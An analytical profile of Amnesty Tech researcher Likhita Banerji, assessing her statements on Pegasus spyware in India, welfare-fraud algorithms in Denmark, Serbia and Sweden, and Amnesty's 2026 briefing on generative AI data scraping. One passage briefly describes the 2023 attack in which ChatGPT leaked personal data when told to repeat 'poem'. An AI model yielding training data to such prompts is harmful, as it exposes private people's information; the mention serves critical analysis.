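# Likhita Banerji: career and human rights work on AI at Amnesty Tech

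## Who is Likhita Banerji, and what is known of her career?

Likhita Banerji is a human rights researcher who heads the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, a team at Amnesty International that investigates how governments use automated systems to make decisions about people. The Lab is part of Amnesty Tech, Amnesty's global programme on technology and human rights. Her public work consists mainly of press statements for Amnesty, a conference panel, and an article on government AI that she wrote with the Lab's founder, Damini Satija. The latest public evidence of her role is *Global*, an Amnesty International press release of 28 May 2026 about the data behind generative AI, in which she speaks as the Lab's head.

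### Amnesty Tech and the Lab

Amnesty Tech grew out of a disagreement inside Amnesty about whether technology was only a means of communication or also a human rights subject. Baker's *The Journey of Amnesty Tech* dates the programme's beginning to 2012, when Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as Project Officer, Technology and Human Rights, its first post of the kind. The Engine Room, a nonprofit that works with civil society groups on technology, produced this case study in 2020 with Amnesty's support. The study relies largely on interviews with the programme's founders and staff, though it is fairly frank about what went wrong.

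The first project was Panic Button, an app that let activists use their phones to alert trusted contacts. It produced false alerts and never had enough resources, and Amnesty later retired it. But it helped O'Carroll explain to senior managers what technology meant for human rights work. After Edward Snowden leaked evidence in 2013 of mass surveillance by the United States and other governments, the leadership began to accept that Amnesty needed a dedicated team.

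The programme was slow to gain funding and staff. O'Carroll and two colleagues, Sherif Elsayed-Ali and Danna Ingleton, promised that the new work would add nothing to Amnesty's budget until they found outside funding. Amnesty's German section paid for three positions, including one for a hacker in Berlin, and the Ford Foundation became an important backer. The founders also had to persuade their own colleagues. O'Carroll told Baker that most Amnesty researchers saw surveillance as "a hazard of doing human rights work", not as a violation to document as they did unlawful detention. The programme expanded its research in 2018, and by mid-2020 it had 15 people in seven countries. It later doubled to a staff of 30, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's undated author page, *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija*.

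In 2020 Amnesty Tech had teams for surveillance, for AI and big data, and for technical investigations of digital attacks (the Security Lab). Baker's case study does not mention an Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which suggests that Amnesty created it later. According to Human Rights Watch's staff profile *Anna Bacciarelli*, Bacciarelli had already started a global programme on AI and algorithmic accountability while she was a researcher at Amnesty, and her work there contributed to its call for a ban on facial recognition.

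Satija joined Amnesty to set up the Lab, and in particular to investigate AI in welfare and social security. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Damini Satija*, a panellist's biography, lists her earlier government policy work as a senior advisory post at the UK government's expert body on data and AI, and a role as the UK's policy expert on the Council of Europe's committee on AI and human rights. She later became interim director of all of Amnesty Tech, and by 9 December 2025 Amnesty International USA was calling her its Programme Director.

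The Lab had seven people, according to *Damini Satija*, an undated Amnesty International USA profile from when she led the Lab. Amnesty International describes them as data scientists, human rights researchers and specialists in economic and social rights. This mix follows a hiring rule that Amnesty Tech had adopted by 2020, after its early technologists struggled with a large bureaucracy. For each technologist, it looked for someone with a more traditional human rights background, such as a researcher, lawyer or advocate.

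Banerji's team studies systems that a state runs more or less openly, such as software that selects benefit claimants for fraud checks, while the Security Lab examines phones for traces of spyware. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) says the team specialises in research, campaigning and advocacy on "state use of automated systems". According to the toolkit, such research is difficult because authorities disclose little about how they deploy the systems, and investigators have trouble reaching the people affected by the decisions.

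### Apple's warnings and the Pegasus findings, 2023

Banerji's earliest documented role at Amnesty involved spyware more than welfare software. On 31 October 2023, Apple sent "threat notifications" to iPhone users in several countries, warning that "state-sponsored attackers" might be targeting their devices. The recipients in India included opposition leaders and journalists. Amnesty International responded the same day, according to its list of news releases. Its response, *Global/India* (2023), quotes Banerji as its "Researcher and Advisor on technology and human rights".

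Apple had been sending such notifications since November 2021. The more invasive kinds of spyware give an attacker unlimited access to a phone and leave almost no trace, so the owner is unlikely to notice anything without a warning or a forensic examination. Newslaundry (2023), an Indian news site, quoted Apple at the time as saying that its detection relied on signals that are "often imperfect and incomplete", and that some warnings might be false alarms and some attacks might go undetected. Apple also declined to explain what triggers a notification, because attackers could use the explanation to adapt.

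Banerji was more definite than Apple, saying the notifications confirmed that state actors' abuse of invasive spyware "continues unabated". She blamed a lack of accountability and transparency for an "atmosphere of impunity". She found the Indian reports especially worrying because state and national elections were months away, and she recalled that activists and journalists in the country had faced unlawful surveillance before. She called for independent authorities to investigate the notifications promptly and impartially, and for all governments to ban highly invasive spyware whose use nobody can independently audit or limit.

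Banerji had a reasonable basis for saying "confirm", since forensic tests after earlier rounds of notifications had found spyware on many recipients' phones. But the word was strong at the time, because nobody had yet published tests from this round. Amnesty International's later guidance, *Apple threat notifications* (2024), more carefully calls a notification "a very strong indication" that someone is targeting a device with advanced spyware. That is a weaker claim than saying the attack took place, and weaker still than saying it succeeded. Banerji was more guarded about who was responsible in India. She spoke of "what appears to be yet another surveillance scandal" and did not accuse the Indian government of this particular attack.

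In December 2023, Amnesty International's *India*, a joint investigation with The Washington Post, provided firmer evidence. The Security Lab had found traces of activity by Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the iPhones of two Indian journalists who had received Apple's warning. They were Siddharth Varadarajan, founding editor of The Wire, and Anand Mangnale, South Asia editor at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

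The Security Lab recovered parts of a "zero-click" exploit, an attack that installs spyware without any action by the phone's owner, from Mangnale's phone. Someone had sent it over iMessage on 23 August 2023, while he was working on a story about alleged stock manipulation by a large Indian conglomerate. His phone was running the latest version of Apple's software, which was still vulnerable. The samples matched BLASTPASS, an NSO exploit. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, publicly identified BLASTPASS that September, and Apple then blocked it with an update.

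An attacker targeted Varadarajan's phone on 16 October, two weeks before Apple's warnings. Amnesty had previously documented that Pegasus infected his phone in 2018. The Security Lab found the same attacker-controlled email address on both his phone and Mangnale's, and concluded that a single Pegasus customer had targeted both men.

These tests support part of what Banerji had said in October. Of the more than 20 warnings that journalists and opposition politicians in India reportedly received, at least two were not false alarms. Amnesty International could not tell whether the spyware attack on Mangnale's phone had succeeded, and it saw no sign that the October attack on Varadarajan's had.

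They do not identify the customer either. NSO says that it sells only to government law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so if its account is true, the customer was a state. NSO would not discuss specific customers, but it told The Washington Post that its contracts contain safeguards against the targeting of journalists and that it cannot see whom its clients target. The evidence about India is circumstantial. In 2022, Mangnale's own organisation reported, from trade databases, that India's Intelligence Bureau had received NSO hardware in April 2017 that fitted the description of equipment for running Pegasus. The Indian authorities have never made clear whether they bought the spyware. Vengattil and Kalra (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Amnesty says India's review of location-tracking plan 'deeply concerning'*, that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government has repeatedly denied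 using it against journalists and activists.

India's Supreme Court set up a technical committee in 2021 to investigate, after an international reporting project alleged widespread use of Pegasus in the country. The committee finished its work in 2022. The court noted that the authorities "did not cooperate", and it has not published the findings.

Banerji does not appear in the December release, and there is no public evidence that she took part in the forensic work. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, the head of the Security Lab, spoke for Amnesty instead, in language very close to hers. Both complained of a "shameful lack of accountability", spoke of impunity, and called for a ban on spyware that nobody can independently audit or limit. Such similarity is normal in a campaigning organisation with an agreed position, but it means that her press quotations may not reflect her personal views, though they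 reliably show what Amnesty chose her to speak about.

### From researcher to head of the Lab

Her speaker page (*Likhita Banerji*) for re:publica, a digital-society conference held in Berlin from 27 to 29 May 2024, gives her title as Head of the Algorithmic Accountability Lab. If the page has not changed since the conference, she became head within the seven months after the Apple statement.

Amnesty seems to have published no announcement of the appointment, and the pages about Satija do not establish when it happened. Amnesty International USA's profile still describes Satija as "currently" head of the Lab, and its photograph is in an upload folder for May 2024, the month of the conference. In the undated podcast notes for *Algorithmic Accountability... and What That Means from a Human Rights Perspective*, Gutu introduces Satija as both head of the Lab and interim director of Amnesty Tech.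 Satija may have run both the programme and the Lab until Banerji took over the Lab, or these descriptions may come from an outdated biography. It is also unclear whether Banerji already worked in the Lab in 2023, because her title at the time did not name a team.

The two-sentence biography that re:publica printed places her work at the intersection of human rights, social justice and technology, with a focus on "technologies of censorship, control, and surveillance that threaten social movements and fuel discrimination". Spyware on a journalist's phone fits the first part of that description. Discrimination is closer to the Lab's work, where the people at risk are more often benefit claimants than dissidents, and where a routine administrative score can cause the harm. The description covers both of her documented jobs, and it suggests that she, or whoever wrote it, saw both as concerned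 with the power that technology gives states over people who have little means of challenging it.

Her conference session with Sombetzki and Appelman, *From discrimination to disinformation*, covered the role of journalists and civil society groups in uncovering harm from AI, including biased welfare algorithms and false information from generative systems. In its programme, re:publica (2024) described investigating a system by testing it from the inside, talking to the people it affects, and reporting on it as a journalist would. It also asked why anyone should persist when information is so hard to get. The same difficulty recurs in Amnesty's toolkit of the following year and, in a different form, in the Pegasus case, where investigators can find an attacker's email address on a phone but not the attacker's name.

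Since then she has spoken and written as the Lab's head on a wider range of subjects. In February 2025 she and Satija published *AI as Double Speak for Austerity* (Banerji and Satija, 2025), an attack on governments' use of AI in public services. In the May 2026 press release she turned from states, the Lab's usual concern, to the companies that build generative AI.

Almost nothing reliable is public about her life before October 2023. No biography gives her education, her earlier employers or the date she joined Amnesty, and she does not appear to have published an account of how she came to this work. She made her comments on India for Amnesty International, in a statement about a worldwide round of warnings, so they are not evidence that she ever worked for Amnesty International India.

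## What does she argue about governments' use of AI, and what evidence supports it?

Banerji makes her main published argument about government AI in *AI as Double Speak for Austerity*, an article she wrote with Satija for the website Tech Policy Press. It appeared on 7 February 2025, days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Banerji and Satija argue that governments promote AI as a way to make public services efficient while cutting the budgets of essential services, and that poor and marginalised people suffer the consequences.

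They begin with two announcements from January 2025: a large rollout of AI across the British public sector, and Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project involving OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX. They see both as part of a trend of states experimenting with AI amid "crushing budget cuts" to housing, education and healthcare. In their view, talk of efficiency hides exclusion, discrimination and surveillance. They add that these experiments are possible only because technology companies are already entangled in the state's infrastructure. They want governments to regulate AI to curb its most harmful uses, and to immediately withdraw any system already found to exclude people or deepen inequality.

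The article is short and polemical, and parts of it are weakly supported. It contains no budget figures, so the link between AI and austerity is mostly assertion. Stargate is a plan to build computing capacity, not to automate a public service. Banerji and Satija cite the launch of DeepSeek as evidence that AI companies make unreliable promises, because the Chinese model cast doubt on American claims about how much computing power AI needs. But the cost of building a model has little to do with whether a benefits system works.

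The better evidence comes from investigations into welfare systems in Serbia, Denmark, Sweden and France. Much of this work predates Banerji's documented time as head of the Lab. Satija led the Lab when the Serbian report came out in December 2023, as the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported at the time. The Danish research ran from May 2022 to April 2024, ending just before Banerji is first publicly recorded as head, though Amnesty published the results that November. Other organisations led the work on Sweden and France.

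### Denmark's fraud-control models

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays many of Denmark's social benefits, distributed about 241 billion kroner (€32 billion) to some 2.4 million people in 2021. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), a Joint Data Unit merges government registers to look for fraud among recipients. The registers cover residence, citizenship, place of birth, family, housing, income, tax, health and car ownership, and foreign authorities supply further data on travel, property and benefits abroad. The law allows this without the consent of recipients or the people they live with. Denmark's labour market agency replied that UDK may collect only non-sensitive data.

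UDK runs its models on people who already receive a benefit. The models estimate whose claim is most likely to involve fraud or error, rather than checking whether someone meets the eligibility rules. The highest-risk cases go on an *undringsliste*, or "wonder list", for investigators at UDK or the local municipality. A caseworker then decides whether to open an investigation. The recipient may have to produce a lease or bank statements, and officials may look at public social media profiles.

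UDK reportedly had about 60 models in 2019. Amnesty obtained partly blacked-out documents on four:

- "Really Single" looks for people who claim the higher rates for single parents or pensioners but may have a partner. It repeatedly splits the data by features such as income, size of home and length of residence, and picks out the recipients who differ most from the rest.
- "Model Abroad" looks for people who have left Denmark without reporting it. It scores the strength of their ties to other countries, using citizenship, border crossings, property and bank accounts.
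- "Fictitious Employment" compares maternity claims with 25 to 30 past cases of fraud or error, all from 2016.
- "Unusual Sickness Absence" groups patterns of sick leave to find odd ones. UDK blacked out most of its inputs.

Amnesty International objects that a search for unusual households is likely to find minorities. It cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived with children and grandchildren, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. UDK's example of a suspicious household, 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, was more extreme. The documents show that housing features weigh heavily in the Really Single model, but they don't show how it would score an ordinary three-generation family.

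The researchers could not settle the question by testing. In *How We Did It*, an account for the Global Investigative Journalism Network that does not name Banerji, the Lab says it first reviewed laws and earlier reporting, then held interviews and focus groups, and then filed freedom of information requests. The team conducted 34 interviews with officials, academics, journalists and recipients. UDK refused a joint audit and withheld its code and data, arguing that the data was sensitive and that fraudsters could learn from the details. It also said that it held no demographic data and routinely overwrote its list of high-risk cases. The Lab's December 2025 Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit offers guidance to investigators who face similar obstacles.

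For this reason, the Danish report mostly describes a risk of discrimination rather than measured discrimination. The exception is Model Abroad, which Amnesty International calls directly discriminatory because it uses citizenship as an input and investigators prioritize people with ties outside the European Economic Area. UDK replied that citizenship carries little weight and alone can never produce more than a weak tie. It said the model flags people only if they also have little or no attachment to Denmark.

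UDK staff told Amnesty that they try to keep the true positive rate, the share of actual fraud and error cases that a model catches, roughly equal across demographic groups. It is unclear how they could do this without demographic data. Equal rates would also show little about how the model treats innocent people, because it could catch half the fraudsters in each of two groups while wrongly flagging 50 honest people in one and 500 in the other.

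Shortly before publication, UDK gave Amnesty these figures for 2023:

| Model | Cases taken from the model | Investigations opened | Benefits stopped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Model Abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Fictitious Employment and a related parental-leave check | 491 | 207 | 72 |

From these, Amnesty International calculated that 54% of the investigations prompted by Really Single led to no further action, as did 65% of those prompted by the parental-leave checks and almost 90% of those prompted by Model Abroad. UDK had warned against this calculation. An investigation may begin in one year and end in the next, so the 135 cases in the first row are not necessarily all among the 292. The percentages should be roughly right if the caseload is fairly steady, but the table alone is not enough to confirm that. The figures also do not show that the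 models are worse than people at selecting cases, because there is no equivalent rate for tip-offs from neighbours or referrals from the police.

Even so, Model Abroad, the model that uses nationality most directly, had a poor result. Officials disagreed about the models' value. UDK's control team, which gets about 30% of its 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year from algorithms, wanted more algorithms. An official in Copenhagen's control unit said of the cases UDK sends that "more often than not there is no fraud".

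### Serbia, Sweden, France and the UK

Since March 2022, Serbia's Social Card registry has gathered data on welfare recipients from government databases, compared it with the eligibility rules, and alerted a social worker to any mismatch. It does not predict fraud. For Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023), researchers interviewed 21 people who had lost assistance, reviewed five appeals, and spoke to social workers and officials. One woman lost her benefits after a human rights group gave her 20,000 dinars (about €170) towards her daughter's funeral, because the registry counted the gift as income. She won on her second appeal, after months without support. A family of nine lost assistance over two cars they had sold for scrap years earlier but never deregistered.

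The Serbian authorities rejected the findings. According to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, the government has called the Social Card merely a "legal source of facts" and denied that an algorithm decides claims. Amnesty accepts that social workers formally make the decisions. But recipients said social workers had told them they could not overrule the system, even when it was plainly wrong.

The Swedish evidence is statistically stronger, though Amnesty did not produce it. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data on thousands of parents whom an algorithm had flagged as suspicious when they claimed benefits for looking after sick children. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had refused to release such data, but a government inspectorate had earlier requested the same records. According to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), the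 journalists applied six standard measures of fairness and found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. People with the highest scores went straight to investigators of suspected crime, not to the caseworkers who deal with honest mistakes. Amnesty reviewed the journalists' method and called on the agency to stop using the system immediately.

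The agency said that the system complied fully with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to a benefit would receive it whether flagged or not. It later stopped using the system while Sweden's data protection authority was inspecting it. The regulator closed its case in November 2025 because the risk had ended, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the system was illegal. The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had withdrawn the system to assess whether it complied with the EU AI Act. It had no plans to bring the system back, since employers now send the agency data on absences. This helps critics of risk scoring, because the agency expects to check claims fairly accurately by confirming whether a parent was off work.

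Banerji and Satija describe an algorithm used in France that looks for overpayments and errors in benefits and gives higher risk scores to disabled people, single parents and people in poverty. They give no figures. In October 2024, Amnesty and fourteen other groups, led by the French digital rights organisation La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system.

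Amnesty took up the British case in July 2025, after the article appeared. Its report on the Department for Work and Pensions warned that AI could worsen existing discrimination in the benefits system, as Computer Weekly noted. Some of the evidence came from the department's own internal assessment, in February 2024, of a model that selects payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for possible fraud investigation. The assessment found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. This shows that there were differences between groups, but not how large they were or why they arose.

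### Did automation cause the harm?

Serbia is the best place to test whether automation caused the harm or only carried out a harsh policy, because figures exist from before and after the change. *Two years of the Social Card Law*, a critique by A 11 Initiative, a Serbian group challenging the law in court, reports that the number of people on financial social assistance was already falling, from 244,160 in 2018 to 226,897 in 2019 and 211,266 in February 2022. By the end of 2022 it had dropped to 182,773, a decline nearly twice as large in ten months as that from 2019 to February 2022. The group's *Social Card continues to push poor people out* puts the number who lost assistance in the law's first four years at more than 60,000.

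The new system therefore probably sped up the decline. But the totals do not separate people whom the registry removed by mistake from people who failed a very strict income test. To qualify, a person's monthly income had to be below 11,445 dinars (€97), which was less than the absolute poverty line. Some of the people Amnesty International interviewed lost support because the registry had correctly found small earnings from collecting and selling scrap, so the harm came from the rule rather than from bad data. Before 2022, though, social workers had some discretion to consider a family's circumstances, and the registry largely ended that. In their article, Banerji and Satija blame both erroneous data and an inadequate welfare system.

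They are less careful about Denmark. They write that UDK's algorithms created "an atmosphere of fear and mass surveillance", but much of the fear that Amnesty International documented came from human officials. Disabled people described caseworkers who repeatedly questioned them about permanent conditions, and officials who searched Facebook for signs of a boyfriend. One man's comparison to "sitting at the end of the gun" comes from the report's discussion of this monitoring, but the GIJN account uses it to illustrate the terror of a fraud investigation.

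Denmark is also an awkward example of austerity. It spends 26% of its GDP on welfare, and when the government created UDK, it hoped to save 35% of administrative costs, which is different from cutting benefits. The Danish case modestly supports the claim about corporate power. NNIT, a company that builds some of the models, cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its contract. But ATP, which runs UDK's operations, is a pension institution set up by law and is not much like the AI companies that the article attacks.

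### The case for automated checks

One possible defence of Denmark's models is that the alternatives may be no better. Denmark pays benefits to 2.4 million people, so it has to check some claims but cannot investigate everyone. Without algorithms it would depend more on anonymous tips and referrals from other authorities, which may be just as prejudiced and are harder to audit. One disability advocate told Amnesty International that investigators acting on neighbours' reports ask single claimants how many people are in the bed at night. UDK also says that no algorithm makes a decision against anyone, because a caseworker must review each case.

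Amnesty argues that an investigation is itself a harm, even if it ends well. Recipients have to prove a negative, such as not living with someone, and Copenhagen's letter to them mentions a "registry comparison" but not an algorithm. Amnesty also argues that UDK processes the data of millions of people to investigate a few thousand, and that simpler evidence, such as tax residency, could show whether a pensioner lives in Denmark. Human rights law permits an intrusion on privacy only if it is necessary and proportionate, and a tool that does not work cannot be necessary. Amnesty therefore has a stronger case against Model Abroad, given that model's results, than against Really Single, which seems to find a fair number of wrong payments.

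At one point Amnesty says that UDK "must ensure false positives do not occur", shortly after explaining that no machine-learning model is completely accurate. No model could meet that standard, and neither could human investigators. Amnesty also makes a more workable demand, that UDK publish its error rates and keep aggregate demographic statistics so that outsiders can see which groups the errors affect.

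### Social scoring and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some forms of "social scoring". The ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that occurs in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Amnesty International argues that UDK's models fit this description because they rate people's trustworthiness every month, using data that other departments collected for other purposes. Amnesty counts the resulting investigations as unfavourable treatment. UDK replied that its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and comply with the law. Amnesty said that UDK had given no detailed evidence for this, and that Denmark should pause the system until UDK did.

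Amnesty's argument that the data came from unrelated contexts is stronger for some data than for others. Marital status in a population register is closely related to a benefit for single people, while foreign bank accounts and travel are less so. Amnesty's case is probably stronger on disproportionate treatment, particularly for Model Abroad. Its staff seemed less confident about the law two weeks after the Danish report, when David Nolan, an investigative researcher at Amnesty Tech, complained in Amnesty International's Swedish statement of the ban's "vague framing". He said it was difficult to tell how the Act would classify Sweden's system, and relied on the right to equality instead.

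If the ban does not apply, Amnesty says UDK's models would still count as "high-risk" under the Act. UDK would then have to manage their risks, keep them under human oversight and explain their role to the people affected, though Amnesty reads the Act as not requiring this until August 2030. Amnesty opposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that the EU proposed in November 2025, which the EU said would simplify it. EU negotiators agreed a final text on 7 May 2026. These are Amnesty's positions, and Banerji does not appear to have commented publicly on the social scoring ban or the Omnibus. Her article with Satija calls for regulation but does not mention the Act.

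Amnesty has since moved towards a broader ban. According to the news list on its *Human Rights in Sweden* page, it published a report on 10 June 2026 arguing that risk-profiling systems used to identify potential offenders breach international law and that governments must ban them. A ban on the whole category would remove the option Amnesty had left UDK in Denmark, which was to show that its models were lawful.

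## What does she argue about generative AI, and how well does the case hold?

Banerji argues that companies built the most popular generative AI products by taking people's personal data from the web without consent, and that governments should act against them. She made this case as the named spokesperson for *Unlawful by design*, a briefing Amnesty International released on 28 May 2026. A copy on the website of Amnesty's Dutch section is titled *Violations in the Shell* (2026). The briefing credits a cover illustrator but no author, so there is no evidence that Banerji wrote it, though her quoted remarks follow its wording closely.

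The briefing is a legal analysis of existing evidence. Amnesty assessed popular tools against human rights standards, using academic papers, media investigations, product documents and its own earlier work. The tools are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, the Chinese model DeepSeek, and the image generators DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Unlike the Danish welfare investigation, the briefing reports no new interviews or tests.

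### From web pages to answers

Amnesty International traces what it calls the data pipeline, in which companies capture data, process it, scale up their models, and release systems whose output reflects that data.

Capture starts with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their contents. Common Crawl, one of the largest public stores of crawled material, reportedly supplied up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT. When OpenAI used it for GPT-3, it covered at least 60 million web domains. Gemini relies on Google Search's crawling infrastructure. Meta has its own crawler, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that its platforms also held "hundreds of billions of publicly shared images". Stable Diffusion and Midjourney depend on LAION-5B, a database of links and captions for at least 2.3 billion images.

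Amnesty gives no evidence about DeepSeek's training data. It discusses DeepSeek mainly because the model refuses to answer questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but the conclusion groups it with the others.

Developers then filter and prepare what they have collected. Amnesty's main complaint about this step is that OpenAI, Google and Meta do not make clear how they keep personal data out. Meta and Google let users opt out of training, but an opt-out does not remove data that a crawler has already taken. Some of that data can appear in a model's answers. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal sensitive personal data by telling it to repeat the word "poem" over and over.

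Much of this evidence is old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Amnesty concedes that it has no data on what went into GPT-5, though it thinks it "highly likely" that newer models build on the same kind of crawling. That is a reasonable inference about data collection. When Amnesty checked the privacy policies of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026, it found that all three still crawled the web for training data. The evidence is weaker on what current models do with that data. ChatGPT leaked personal information under the "poem" attack in 2023, but this does not show that the models of 2026 leak it as easily.

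### Why Amnesty calls the scraping unlawful

The legal argument rests on Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. An interference must have a basis in clear law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. People do not give up this protection by posting something publicly. Amnesty quotes the UN human rights office as saying that public sharing of information "does not render its substance unprotected".

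Amnesty then compares bulk scraping to facial recognition, which needs a large reference database of faces, usually gathered without people's knowledge. Amnesty has long held that indiscriminate mass surveillance can never be proportionate. Bulk scraping also collects everyone's data without their knowledge or consent, so Amnesty concludes that it isn't proportionate either.

The analogy fits how companies collect the data better than what they do with it. A facial recognition system exists to identify people, while a language model learns patterns from text and reveals facts about private individuals mostly as a by-product. Amnesty replies that generative AI can also strengthen surveillance, and cites press reports that Israeli forces trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. But that data allegedly came from state surveillance, not web scraping.

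Amnesty also argues almost entirely from proportionality and hardly considers another part of its own test, whether building a general-purpose AI system is a legitimate aim. The covenant binds states, which must protect people from intrusions by private actors as well as by the state. Companies' responsibilities come mainly from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty. "Unlawful" in the title is therefore Amnesty's reading of human rights standards, and no court has ruled that these systems are unlawful by design.

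The text is less consistent than the title. In one place Amnesty writes that some tools "risk violating" privacy laws, and in another that systems built on unlawful scraping are "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law. The text's most useful claim is the narrower one that scraping should count as unlawful where developers are not open about the source of their data and have no process for excluding personal data.

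### Bias, freedom of thought and the environment

Amnesty's claim that larger datasets amplify hatred comes mainly from a 2023 study led by Abeba Birhane. She and her colleagues found hateful content in the captions of image datasets and racist classifications by models, particularly of Black men. Both problems got worse as the datasets grew. This is good evidence that collecting more of the web does not dilute its worst material, but it does not show that a 2026 chatbot is more racist than a smaller predecessor, because developers also filter data and give models further training to avoid hateful answers.

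Other studies in the briefing show bias in particular products. Women make up 64% of Australia's pharmacists, but only 29.7% of the pharmacists in one set of DALL-E images were women, and none had dark skin. The most recent example, an October 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, found caste bias in GPT-5. Bias has clearly persisted since GPT-3, but these examples do not show whether it increases with scale.

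The argument about freedom of thought is weaker. International law treats this right as absolute, so a state cannot restrict it even in an emergency. Amnesty argues that people tend to trust large models, that repeated exposure to false or biased material shapes their beliefs, and that predictive suggestions can change what they were about to write. It concludes that such suggestions "may constitute coercion". But the UN report it relies on gives weight to whether a malicious actor exploits an imbalance of power, and Amnesty accepts that predictive text may not be malicious. If ordinary suggestion did violate an absolute right, no safeguard could justify it, and much advertising would be unlawful too. Consent to using training data would not solve the problem either, because a model trained only on licensed text would still make suggestions.

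On the environment, Amnesty cites Google's reported 48% rise in greenhouse gas emissions since 2019 and a 29% rise at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024, and links both to data centres. It also cites residents' resistance to new data centres in drought-hit Cerrillos, Chile, and Querétaro, Mexico. These local conflicts are well chosen, but the emissions figures cover whole companies, and Google's baseline is three years before the launch of ChatGPT. The figures therefore don't measure how much generative AI added to emissions, let alone how much came from training on scraped data.

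Banerji appears to have made no public statement on loss of control of AI or other extreme risks. However, Amnesty's French and Italian sections signed a joint op-ed that called potential existential risks "a distraction". European Civic Forum republished it as *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025).

### What the companies said

Amnesty wrote to ten companies. Google, Midjourney, Stability AI, DeepSeek and VMware had not replied by the time of publication. The other five had:

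| Company | Main concern put to it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scraping and related rights risks | It limits personal information in training, partly by excluding sources that aggregate large amounts of it, and trains models not to answer requests for private information. |
| Meta | Scraping and related rights risks | It follows UN and OECD principles but had no time for a detailed response. It sent links to its reports and policies. |
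| Microsoft | Environmental harm | An independent firm assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI in 2024–25. It is investing in carbon-free energy and does not intend to pass data centres' electricity costs on to households. |
| Amazon | Environmental harm | It assessed risks in its cloud business in 2025 and recognises those in mineral supply chains. Its Querétaro design will not need a continuing supply of cooling water. |
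| Intel | Discrimination | It carries out human rights checks but may not control every use of its products. |

Only two of the six AI developers that Amnesty asked about scraping answered, and only OpenAI addressed the substance. Amnesty responded that it had not verified OpenAI's claims and that they did not directly affect its findings. But they do bear on the findings, because Amnesty says a process for excluding personal data is missing. OpenAI's reply does not settle the matter, since OpenAI describes limiting personal data rather than removing it, and outsiders cannot check the training data. Amnesty would have done better to make that argument than to set the reply aside.

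### The two demands

Amnesty wants states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built with unlawful web scraping, and companies to stop scraping personal data for AI training without consent. In the briefing's press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, Banerji says that companies' design choices "are not inevitable" and that "a different trajectory of technology development is possible" if authorities act urgently. She objects here to how companies make generative AI, whereas her 2025 article with Satija mainly criticised AI companies' hold over public services.

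The scope of the ban differs between the briefing and the press release. The briefing defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection of training data "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". The press release omits that qualification, so it would cover any bulk scraping, even by a developer that filtered out personal data. The briefing's conclusion also extends the ban to systems with a demonstrated pattern of discrimination, which the press release does not mention.

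"Standalone" products are those companies develop and market solely for their generative abilities, such as chatbots and image generators. The definition excludes products that add generative AI as a feature, such as a word processor with an optional writing assistant. A state could therefore ban a chatbot while allowing the same model, trained on the same data, inside an office program. A model that a company sells only to other developers, with no interface of its own, also seems to fall outside the ban. Amnesty does not explain these exceptions, and they fit poorly with its privacy argument, because the alleged violation happens during data collection, before anyone decides how to package the model. The demand on companies avoids this problem because it covers all scraping for AI training.

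The press mostly summarised the briefing without testing it. The Indian broadcaster NDTV called its findings a "verdict". *Amnesty International raises concerns about use of unlawful data collection systems*, on the legal news site JURIST, reported that Amnesty wanted to prohibit "data collection systems", which sounds like a ban on scraping rather than on finished products. *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights*, in The Freelance, recommended reading the whole text and quoted Amnesty's more cautious sentence about tools that "risk violating" privacy laws.

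### Is scraping personal data always unlawful?

European regulators do not think so. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, offers six legal grounds for processing personal data, and consent is only one of them. Another is "legitimate interest". According to *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, an organisation relying on this ground must meet three conditions:

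- It must pursue a lawful and clearly stated interest.
- It must need the data, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative.
- The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

On 7 July 2026, about six weeks after Amnesty's briefing, the EDPB applied the same conditions to AI training in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. Safeguards can help a developer meet the third condition, and the EDPB suggests excluding certain categories of data or certain websites and collecting only freely accessible data. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Caught in the web*, reads the draft as making legitimate interest the most likely ground for scraping and effectively ruling out consent. This is a problem for Amnesty's demand, because a crawler has no practical way to ask billions of people for permission.

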